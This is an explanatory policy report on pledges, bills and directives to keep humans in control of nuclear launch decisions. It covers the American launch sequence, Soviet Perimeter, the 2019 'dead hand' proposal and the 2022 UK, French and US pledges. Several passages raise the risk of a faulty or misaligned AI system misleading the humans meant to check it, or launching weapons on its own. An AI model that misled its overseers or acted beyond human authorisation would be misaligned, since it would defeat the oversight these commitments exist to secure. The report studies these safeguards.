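# International commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

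## How a launch decision is made, and what was automated before 2022

Since 2022, the governments of the main nuclear-armed states have declared, in different words, that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France published such pledges in 2022. The American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024, and Russia, India and Pakistan have made their own statements. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, describes a broad but loose consensus. As of July 2026, these governments had not agreed on definitions or on limits to the use of AI in nuclear operations.

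The pledges respond to the worry that an AI system could start a nuclear war because it is faulty or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. Requiring a human to give the final order blocks the most direct way this could happen. It does less to stop a president from ordering a launch because a computer has falsely reported an attack. How much a pledge protects therefore depends on what software already does between the first sensor reading and the launch, and on how people use its output.

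Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, computers and links by which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. The American system is the best documented. According to the Congressional Research Service, it gathers information on threats, advises the president on response options, passes his choice to the forces and controls their targeting. Launch authority, the power to give a valid order to use nuclear weapons, belongs to the president alone. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that he need not consult anyone and that his order stands even if every adviser objects.

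### The American launch sequence

The tightest deadline comes with launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an incoming attack and before it lands. Missiles from Russia take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. An American launch order takes only minutes to send, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, notes that nobody can countermand it if the alarm proves false. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command who had been a missile launch officer, divided the half hour into steps in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The timings below are his, and the right-hand column shows the part software plays, as he and Knight-Boyle describe it.

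| Minutes after a Russian launch | Step | Software's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites pick up the missiles' exhaust plumes | Detects and transmits |
| By 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are of an attack | Interprets; people judge |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and call in advisers | Transmits |
| 9 to 10 | A commander briefs the president on the threat and the options | Proposes nothing |
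| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates; ground radars pick up the missiles | Detects and interprets |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his identity | Transmits |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order | Transmits |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, set the targets and command the launch | Transmits |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Carries out the crews' command |
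| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | None |

Detection is the most automated step. The satellites watch the whole earth for the heat of large rocket engines and send their data to ground stations for processing. The results go immediately to North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Blair notes that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

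Software then tracks the missiles and estimates where they will land, but people judge whether the threat is real. The warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America. According to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, analysts also consider whether the international situation makes an attack plausible. The system also relies on dual phenomenology, which means confirming a missile attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault that causes a false reading in one should not affect the other.

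This safeguard is hard to apply in the time available. The ground radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, have a range of about 3,000 miles and detect a missile in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. By Blair's timings, the president is already on the phone by then, and the warning is based only on satellite data. Knight-Boyle notes that a president under this pressure could order a launch before the radar data arrives.

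Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers usually start the conference with advisers who work out what is happening, then add more senior people, and bring in the president last. In a massive surprise attack, they would bring the president in immediately. Some advisers may not reach a telephone in time, and Blair says those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. If the discussion turns to nuclear strikes, the Pentagon command center opens a separate, formal decision conference.

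The president chooses from options that planners prepared long in advance. Working from his written guidance, they select targets, match weapons to them and submit the plans to lawyers. The result is a short menu in the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase nicknamed "the football". The menu was a thick set of war plans until Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it quickly. The president may also ask for a new option, and Strategic Command can put together a small strike fairly quickly, though not one with hundreds of weapons. He may also wait for the incoming missiles to land. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes.

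Authentication guards against an impostor but does not check whether the decision is sound. The president proves who he is by reading a code from a card called the "biscuit". The command center then turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews compare the authentication codes in the message with codes from their own safes. Each squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, who enter the plan number in their launch computers and turn keys together. Two crews are enough to fire the squadron's missiles, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three refused. On a submarine, four officers must take part, and the missiles are ready about fifteen minutes after the order.

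Chambers and colleagues argue that a warning does not lead automatically to a launch. A president and his advisers can go back and forth between assessing the attack and weighing responses, and they can always choose to do nothing. Successive administrations have also made it policy not to rely on launch under attack, since bombers and submarines would survive a first strike. A president can also start the process when no missiles are in the air. There is then no deadline, and officers have time to ask him why he wants to use nuclear weapons and to refuse an illegal order.

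In other countries, the main difference is how quickly a leader must decide. The British prime minister and the French president each hold launch authority, and because both countries keep missile submarines at sea, neither leader has to fire before an attack lands. Russia's president has a launch-on-warning option much like the American one and sends his orders through the General Staff. In China, the top leadership of the Communist Party holds launch authority, and for decades the country kept most warheads separate from their missiles.

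### In the loop, on the loop and decision support

A human is in the loop when a system cannot act until a person selects or authorises the action. The phrase comes from policy on conventional weapons, and the Arms Control Association traces it to a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a human operator must select and authorise each engagement of specific targets. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an air-defence gun has a human on the loop if it fires at incoming rockets unless its operator intervenes.

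The American launch chain has humans in the loop at several points. No missile leaves its silo without a president's order and the action of at least two crews. But the president fits the definition imperfectly, because he picks an option whose targets planners chose months or years earlier. A nuclear system with a human on the loop would prepare and send the order by itself unless somebody stopped it in time. When that person has only a few minutes to respond to alarming information, this is a much weaker safeguard than requiring a human to start the launch.

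Decision support is software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who then decides. It includes existing programs that turn infrared readings into missile tracks, and would include a program that recommended an entry from the black book. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues proposed that the United States build better tools for presenting critical information to a president in a nuclear crisis, to save him time. A human can use all these tools and still be in the loop at the moment of decision. A statement that a human stays in the loop therefore does not specify whether it covers only the order or also the warning and advice on which the order rests.

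### Perimeter and the American standing orders

Governments tried to make retaliation automatic long before modern AI, and the first American attempt did not use computers. Knight-Boyle recounts that from 1957 to 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance provided for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. People would have carried out these orders, but the orders left them no room for judgment, even about who had attacked. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he did. Later administrations gradually withdrew the remaining advance authority from commanders. The last formal grant, to the head of NORAD, seems to have ended in 1992.

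Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could give an order, so in the 1980s the Soviet military fielded a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday* calls the planned response "nearly automatic" and notes that Moscow kept it secret from the United States. The basic mechanism is largely undisputed. Once somebody switches it on, Perimeter monitors contact with the leadership. If contact fails in what looks like a nuclear attack, special missiles take off and broadcast launch codes to the nuclear forces below.

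How much people have to do between Perimeter's activation and a launch is less certain. American writers often repeat the phrase "ultrafast and automated" from *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War arms race, but Hoffman also describes a human crew. Drawing on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command, he writes that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. In the system that entered service, a senior authority had to activate Perimeter in a crisis, sensors had to register nuclear explosions, and communications with the General Staff had to be dead. A few duty officers in a deep bunker then had to launch the command missiles.

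In that account, a human stayed in the loop, but was alone, had been given launch authority in advance, and depended on instrument readings. The evidence that the crew existed comes from a few former Soviet officers. Russia has published no description of the system. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of its missile forces, has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved, but nobody outside the Russian military can say whether today's version has the same crew or how free its members would be to refuse.

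### What the human check caught

People in the warning chain were there to catch false alarms. In November 1979 the American missile-warning system displayed a large Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a test scenario into it. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Officers identified both errors before any president had to make a decision. According to Chambers and colleagues, the same was true of every other false missile warning in the American record.

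The Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when relations with Washington were very bad, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Radar had not confirmed the launches, and he doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

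The causes differed: a human mistake in 1979, a broken component in 1980 and, in the Soviet case, probably a trick of the light. People recognized the alarms as false by relying on sources other than the equipment that had raised them, including other sensors, a telephone call and a sense of what an attack should look like. Chambers and colleagues conclude that safeguards added since then make a massive American launch on a wholly false warning extremely unlikely. That may be right, but there have been only a handful of alarms to judge from, and the American ones came in peacetime, when a surprise attack was hard to believe. In a war, the context would make a false warning more believable. Chambers and colleagues also see the greater danger in a conflict already under way, where leaders with little time misread what the enemy has done or intends to do.

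### The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the human part of this chain had become too slow (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). The defence website War on the Rocks published the article, and Air University, the US Air Force's education arm, reposted it. Soviet bombers had needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about thirty minutes and submarine missiles to about fifteen. Hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more, might leave six minutes, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning.

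Lowther and McGiffin considered building forces that could absorb a first strike, striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and placing weapons close enough to Russia and China to put their leaders under the same time pressure. They found drawbacks in each and added another option, in which the president would decide in advance how to answer various kinds of attack, and an AI system would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this went beyond Perimeter, since the system would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming strike. They also conceded that AI fails often and that nuclear war, unlike the board game Go, offers no practice matches to learn from. They wrote that their main concern was that decision time was shrinking, whichever remedy the country chose.

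Replies to the article came quickly. Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summed up the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said an early-warning algorithm would be trained "entirely on simulated data" because no large body of data on real nuclear attacks exists (quoted in Penn Today's *Strangelove redux*). Futurism's *Doomsday Machine* repeated another of Field's points, that people tend to trust a machine's output over human judgment. Researchers call this automation bias when people accept the output despite other evidence that should make them doubt it, and it matters even for a system that only advises. Peter Singer of the think tank New America told Motherboard that the article had some good ideas, such as more spending on reconnaissance, and others that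 crossed into "bad science fictionland".

The most detailed answer, O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019), disputed the premise, finding that most of the new Russian weapons did little to shorten the president's time to decide. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which a missile releases to manoeuvre through the atmosphere, travels more slowly than an ordinary warhead over long distances, so it leaves more time before impact, although the point of impact is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo threatens ports but cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. O'Brien granted that cruise missiles off the coast are a real danger to Washington, but they had been one for decades.

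O'Brien then argued that the system would fail even if the premise held. An enemy would have strong reason to feed false data to American sensors before a war and to attack those sensors once it began. A Go program gets complete and accurate data about the board, but a launch system would have to assess whether its data was still accurate. If its designers made it cautious enough to handle missing and contradictory data, it would lose the speed that was the reason for building it. O'Brien did support using AI to sort intelligence. He recalled a Soviet freighter that American intelligence had photographed in 1962, first loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the pictures only in January 1963, after the missile crisis. He concluded that AI should aid decisions but never make them, and that mobile command posts or in-flight refuelling for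 the president's aircraft could gain time more safely.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expressed a similar view that September. The center's purpose was to spread AI through the armed forces. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reports that he described himself as the strongest possible supporter of that work but named nuclear command and control as the one area where he paused.

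Lowther and McGiffin revised the design five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In peacetime, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up the warning and show the president the response closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on during a crisis, the software would authorise that response by itself. Several differently designed algorithms would have to produce the same assessment, and a person would step in if they did not.

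The redundancy is weaker than it appears because algorithms that learn from the same simulated attacks may share the same mistakes. Every program that read the same feed could classify a test scenario like the one in 1979 as a real attack. If the algorithms disagreed, the delay that the system was meant to eliminate would return. In automatic mode, the president's peacetime choice does not put a human in the loop, because he would have approved a rule for a type of attack and software would decide whether an attack of that type was under way. Manual mode is harder to object to on this ground, because the president would still give the order. However, the software would be proposing a response rather than only interpreting data, at the point in the chain where he has the least time to question it.

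### The commission's case for a declaration

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and defence. A chapter of its 2021 final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, takes a position between the two camps of 2019. It opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons, but recommends that the United States declare publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to do the same.

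This would change nothing in practice for the United States, where policy already required the president's explicit authorisation. The commission saw value in a public statement because it could ease other governments' fears of a surprise attack under AI control and encourage them to make equivalent pledges. The commission accepted that nobody could verify such pledges, but argued that they could still be stabilising, because a state that is confident its rivals are not building risky automated command systems has less reason to build one itself.

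Although the commission called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, it described something closer to what game theorists call an assurance game. Each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too, and automates only out of fear that the other will. Promises can help in that situation because each side lacks confidence in the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can check does very little. Promises also help less if a government has its own reasons to automate. Soviet leaders built Perimeter because they feared dying before they could retaliate, and an American promise to keep humans in charge of American weapons would not have removed that fear.

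In a footnote to the recommendation, the commission conceded that some governments might hand launch authority to machines because they trust machines more than their own officers to carry out the order. It doubted that a political agreement could sway these governments, but thought that offering one would at least expose their conduct as irresponsible. In another footnote, it said that AI should assist in early warning, in detecting launches and in combining data from several sensors, where it might weed out false alarms. The commission thus wanted only humans to authorise launches, but a larger role for software in the warning that precedes authorisation. It asked the Pentagon to put the affirmation in its next Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of American nuclear policy, due in 2022.

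## The American, British and French pledges of 2022

Britain made the first pledge in June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence published the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a plan for bringing AI into every part of the armed forces. In a short passage on nuclear deterrence, the UK government promised to keep its nuclear weapons under "human political control" at all times and urged the other nuclear states to promise the same.

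In the same sentence, ministers allowed for AI in the nuclear force itself, writing that human political control would hold "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". They wrote that AI might encourage escalation at machine speed, but might also lower the risk of miscalculation by giving leaders better modelling and information. They promised to study how AI would affect nuclear, cyber and space forces together. The passage does not rule out any particular use of AI.

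A joint text from France, the United Kingdom and the United States followed within weeks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states (these three, China and Russia), and its members meet every few years to review how it is working. The conference due in 2020 met in New York in August 2022. The three governments submitted a three-page working paper to it, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), dated 29 July. Paragraph 5 lists nine measures for reducing the risk of nuclear war. In item vii, the governments promise "human control and involvement" for every action that is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons.

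The paper came five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the war shaped it. In January 2022 the leaders of all five NPT nuclear-weapon states, including Vladimir Putin, had declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The three Western governments presented their list as a way of carrying out that declaration. They accused Russia of "reckless nuclear actions" and called on it to recommit to the January statement in words and deeds. Their foreign ministries took the same position on 1 August in the UK government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022), which mentions the working paper but not AI or human control.

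The list described how responsible nuclear states behave, and the three governments contrasted this behaviour with Russian threats. The item on human control comes between one about preventing accidents and unauthorised detonations and another about secure communication between capitals. It begins "Consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments presented it as existing practice rather than a new restraint. They offered the list as material that the conference could endorse, but Russia objected to the draft final document and the conference closed without one.

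The American text, the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, came last, on 27 October. In it, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Sydney Kakuk, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, noted that the administration had begun work on the review well before the invasion of Ukraine, and that Putin's threats had since drawn far more attention to nuclear policy.

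The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had wanted the United States to affirm in this document that only human beings can authorise nuclear use. The Pentagon instead promised to keep a human in the loop. This is broader than the commission's proposal because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the authorisation, but looser because keeping a human in the loop is a less exact requirement than having only humans authorise. The Pentagon's sentence does not mention AI. It closes a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches, which explains that land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that American forces can absorb a first attack.

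The table shows which actions each 2022 pledge covers, what part a human must play in them, and how binding the text is. The same questions help in reading later pledges.

| | British strategy, June | Joint working paper, July | American review, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Control of nuclear weapons "at all times"; no mention of warning or advice | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | The same, for a president's decisions to begin or end use |
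| The human's part | "Human political control" | "Human control and involvement" | A human "in the loop" |
| Force | Ministry policy | Joint statement of policy to a treaty conference | Pentagon policy, which a later administration can replace |
| AI | Named, and allowed for | Not named | Not named in the pledge |

The joint and American pledges do not mention AI, which has an advantage. Their promise of human control applies to any kind of automation, including a simple switch like the one Soviet designers considered for Perimeter, so nobody has to settle whether a given program counts as AI.

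### Which actions the pledges cover

If an AI system reported an attack that was not happening, and a prime minister believed it and ordered a launch, the British government would still have kept the promise it made in June, because a human politician would have controlled the weapons throughout. The joint and American pledges include the word "informing", so they also cover the warning and advice that a leader receives before giving an order.

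The Pentagon's own account of nuclear command shows how far back. In the 2022 review, the US Department of Defense lists five essential functions:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and working out what kind of attack it is;
- adapting nuclear plans;
- holding the conference in which the president decides;
- receiving and executing his orders;
- managing and directing the forces.

Detection, planning and the conference all give the president what he needs to decide. On a plain reading, the promise about actions that inform his decision therefore covers them, just as the promise about executing it covers the launch crews.

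The warning teams, who judge whether a threat is real, are the clearest case. If the Pentagon replaced them with software that sent its own confidence rating straight to the president's conference, no human would be in the loop for an action that plainly informs the president's decision. That would break both the American pledge and the joint one. If Britain did the equivalent, it would break the joint pledge but could still claim to have kept the promise in its own strategy.

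Smaller changes are harder to judge. The teams might stay in place while a program chose which sensor readings they saw, or an officer might brief the president from a list of options that software had ranked. A person would still take part in every step, so the government could maintain that it had kept its pledge. On that reading, the pledge requires human involvement but does not limit what software shows people, and a faulty or misaligned system could mislead the people meant to catch its errors.

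The scope of the commitments also depends on the word "critical", which neither the working paper nor the American pledge defines. A narrow reading would cover only the steps without which no decision or launch could happen, such as assessing the attack and transmitting the order. A wide reading would cover anything that could mislead a president if it went wrong. That might include an intelligence summary that software wrote a week before the crisis, because it could affect how analysts judged a later warning. Neither document specifies who would decide between the readings.

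Nine pages after its pledge, the Pentagon lists what it wants for the next generation of its command system, including better warning and attack assessment and "advanced decision support technology". The passage does not specify AI. The plan is compatible with the pledge as long as people remain involved, but together they suggest that the department expected software to play a larger part in informing launch decisions.

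### What the human must do

"Political control" suggests that authority over the weapons rests with an elected leader, in Britain the prime minister. It does not require a person to be involved in passing sensor data to the prime minister or in passing the prime minister's order to the submarine.

The joint wording is more demanding because it promises both human "control" and human "involvement" for every critical action. "Control" implies that a person can stop or change what happens, while "involvement" could mean as little as watching a screen. The three governments did not explain either word.

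Britain later explained what it means by human involvement in military AI generally. In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), ministers wrote that involvement occurs at many points in a system's life, whenever qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" its behaviour. They included work done before a weapon is used, such as testing and operator training. They also thought that a fast air-defence system might need more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city.

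Ministers did not apply this definition to nuclear weapons, and doing so would weaken the joint pledge. Even the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2024 might meet it, because a president who chose the responses in peacetime would have influenced and limited the system's behaviour. The word "control" in the joint pledge ought to exclude this arrangement, but readers have to infer this because the text has no rule about when the human must act.

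The American phrase has a clearer source, the Pentagon's 2012 definition for weapons. That definition suits the order to launch but is awkward when applied to informing a decision, because the operator has no target to select. Satellite warning data already reaches the command centres without anybody approving it. If the Pentagon regarded that transmission as a critical action and applied its definition strictly, it would already have been breaking its pledge when it published it. More probably, the Pentagon means that a person must assess the data before the president relies on it, which is a sensible requirement but one the review does not state.

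A human also needs enough time to make the check worthwhile. Both texts cover this separately from human control. In item v of the working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promise procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The Pentagon makes a similar promise and expects time for full deliberation in "the most plausible scenarios". The exception is a sudden, massive attack, which would leave a president only minutes. In that case, a policy of not relying on launch under attack may protect human judgement more than a promise to keep a human in the loop, because a president who knows that his submarines will survive can wait for better information.

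### What force the texts have

The three texts are firm statements of policy that use "will" rather than "should", but none is a treaty or a statute, and none provides for inspections, compliance reports or penalties for changing course. A new American administration can write a new posture review, and the British ministry planned to refresh its whole AI strategy after two years. The joint paper is probably the most awkward to abandon, because a government that did so would publicly break with two allies. It is also the only one of the three texts that includes France. According to the Arms Control Association, the French government referred to the August 2022 commitment when it restated its position in 2026.

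Outsiders have little means of checking whether the governments keep their pledges. In the 2022 review, the Pentagon promised to commission an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of its nuclear weapons, command system and warning sensors, as Congress had directed. Such a study could reveal dangerous software, but the review does not list human involvement in all critical actions among its subjects.

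### The House of Lords asks for a ban

Members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, soon pressed the government on how much its pledge left open. *Proceed with Caution*, published by their committee on AI in weapon systems on 1 December 2023, recommended that Britain lead international efforts to prohibit the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but did not ask ministers to reword the pledge.

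The committee gave its reasons in *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary published by the UK Parliament. Members accepted that AI could make nuclear command more effective, but feared that it would leave less time for decisions and so cause misunderstandings between states in a crisis. An enemy might hack an AI tool or tamper with its training data. People might also treat its outputs as facts "when they are statistical correlations". Each of these failures could happen even with a politician in full control of the weapons, so the June 2022 promise does not address them.

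The UK government responded to each recommendation in February 2024. It rejected some outright, including a proposed definition of autonomous weapons, and accepted others, such as better training for operators. It neither accepted nor rejected the proposed nuclear ban. Instead, it repeated the sentence from its 2022 strategy almost word for word, including the phrase "regardless of any use of AI". It added that Britain was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment and would continue to take part in international talks on the strategic risks of AI.

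Ministers could also have given a better answer by quoting the joint working paper, to which Britain had put its name. Its promise covers actions that inform a decision, so it comes closer to the committee's worries. Quoting it would have invited questions about which British warning and intelligence systems count as critical, but the reply does not show whether ministers left it out for that reason.

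The Lords debated the matter on 19 April 2024. According to the proceedings republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2024), the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, complained that ministers accept human control in nuclear command but "do not commit to removing AI entirely". He granted that machine learning could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources and protect the command system against cyberattack. But he thought the possible consequences were so grave that the government should at least lead the effort for a ban.

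Replying on "autonomous nuclear weapons", the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, called on all other nuclear states to match Britain's commitment to "always maintaining human political control over nuclear capabilities". This addressed the fear that a machine might launch by itself. Lisvane had also raised hacked tools, poisoned data and false confidence in statistics, but the minister said nothing about those that was specific to nuclear command. Lisvane closed by saying that he and the minister would have to agree to disagree on some issues, at least for now.

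A ban would also have needed careful drafting. When the report came out, Lisvane acknowledged in an interview carried by Airforce Technology that intelligence gathered with the help of AI may feed into political decisions. A prime minister could receive such intelligence from outside the nuclear command system, and a ban confined to that system would not cover it. The committee's proposal would therefore have blocked more of the ways AI could influence a launch decision than the government's pledge did, but not all of them.

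Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the wording. In February 2025 a member of the Lords asked what work was under way on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and who was doing it. Lord Coaker, the new defence minister, replied that research on the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was in progress, declined to give details of nuclear command, and repeated the 2022 sentence (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2025).

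### Whether the pledges cost anything

One objection is that the three governments gave up nothing, because none of them wanted to hand launch authority to a machine. Their own description of the practice as long-standing policy supports this objection, and American policy already required the president's explicit authorisation. A rival also learns very little from such a promise, since a government that secretly meant to automate its forces could make the same one.

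The objection is strongest for the launch order and weaker for warning and advice. Armed forces do want software that detects attacks sooner and presents options faster, as the Pentagon's modernisation plans show. A promise to keep human control over these actions could slow a military down or require it to keep staff whom software could replace. But it would have these effects only if "critical" were defined strictly enough to exclude a tool that somebody wanted to buy, and each government may interpret the word for itself.

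Lowther and McGiffin had argued in 2019 for automating the launch order, and other strategists may come to agree with them if they believe that warning times are shrinking. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness warned the Lords committee that it "might be tempting" to back up deterrence with "so-called dead hands". The witness thought that delegating launch to AI in advance could strengthen deterrence for a while, but only by raising the danger of an accidental or mistaken launch. A later government may therefore give up a good deal by keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice today, if it fears that an enemy could kill its leaders before they can respond.

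A later leader who wanted an automatic launch system would have to withdraw a public promise or break it in secret. Officers, legislators and allies who opposed the system could quote the promise back at the government without first having to win the argument that humans should decide. A determined leader could overcome these political obstacles, but they are larger than they would be if no government had ever put the principle in writing.

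A written text also gives other states something to match, as Britain asked them to do. The joint wording about informing and executing decisions came from a paper that never mentions AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the closing document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea repeats it almost unchanged. The three original governments and Pakistan endorsed that document. The American pledge has also outlasted a change of president, since the Trump administration restated it in 2026.

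All this is good evidence that the wording lasts and spreads, but it does little to show that the wording restrains anyone. No government that has repeated it is known to have wanted an automatic launch system and given it up, so the restraint that the norm's defenders value is still untested.

The three governments may also have made their pledge harder for rivals to adopt by the way they presented it. The National Security Commission had wanted Russia and China to make equivalent pledges, but the three governments' working paper included the pledge in a list that opened by condemning Russia. Russia could not easily have endorsed that list in August 2022 without appearing to accept the accusation, although it might not have objected to item vii on its own.

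## US bills, directives and the first statute, 2023–2024

On 26 April 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* to write human control of nuclear launches into law. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version on 1 May with three colleagues. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) described the bill as part of a flurry of activity on AI in Congress that spring. In the bill's findings, which give the reasons for it, the sponsors quoted the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop. A statute would outlast the administration that made that promise, because only Congress can repeal one.

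### The 2023 bill and its ban on spending

The bill's one operative sentence would have barred the government from spending money in any fiscal year "to use an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" either to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch.

Congress often writes prohibitions this way because the Constitution allows the government to spend only money that Congress has made available. An official cannot lawfully pay for a forbidden activity even if the president wants it. An official who does so risks discipline under the Antideficiency Act, and prosecution if the breach is wilful.

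The House's 2024 defence bill, the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, contained several such bans. One barred the Pentagon from using its funds to fly currency to the Taliban. Another barred it from paying EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, for work in China that the Chinese government supported. Unlike the nuclear bill, which had no end date or waiver, the EcoHealth ban covered only fiscal 2025, and the defence secretary could waive it by sending Congress a detailed justification within fourteen days.

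A spending ban has to work long before a crisis, because a launch takes minutes and no auditor or judge could step in. An automated launch system would take years to build, and officials would have to sign contracts and request budgets along the way. But the sponsors drafted the ban loosely. They forbade spending money to "use" such a system, and neither that word nor "deploy" in the section's heading clearly covers research and development. A Pentagon programme office could have argued that building and testing one was lawful as long as nobody switched it on.

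The bill's sponsors defined meaningful human control as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use". The timing requirement would have banned the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2024, in which the president would control the targets in advance but software would control the time of launch.

The ban applied only to autonomous weapon systems, which the sponsors defined by reference to Pentagon policy as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without needing further human intervention. It covered targeting by such weapons, but would not have affected software that proposed targets to human planners or warned a president of incoming missiles. Although the sponsors had quoted the 2022 pledge about "informing" decisions, the ban did not cover systems that only provide information.

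The bill would have fixed the definition as it stood on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban by rewriting its policy. Such a rewrite was a real possibility by 2026, because a House committee had approved a draft defence bill that would instruct the Pentagon to update the policy, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

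The 2023 bill did not pass, although some press accounts have said it did. The House sent its version to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, and the legislative tracker LegiScan (2023) lists no later action. Another tracker, BillTrack50 (2023), lists the Senate version's last action as its referral to the Armed Services Committee on 1 May 2023. Unpassed bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so this one expired in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, classes it as defunct.

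Lieu also tried to add a human-control requirement to the annual defence bill. In July 2023, Kasperowicz's *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill* (Fox News) reported bipartisan support for the amendment. Senior military leaders said they already followed this principle, which explains why the proposal met little open opposition and why the Pentagon could consider a law unnecessary.

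### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The sponsors took their definition from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Officials issued this executive rule under their existing powers and can change it without a vote in Congress. The deputy defense secretary approved the current edition on 25 January 2023 to replace one from 2012. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

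The central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department did not define the phrase in either edition, as Arms Control Today noted. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new edition a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the old one.

The more specific rules partly clarify its meaning. Operators must be able to understand what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further input. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could help expose misaligned systems as well as faulty ones.

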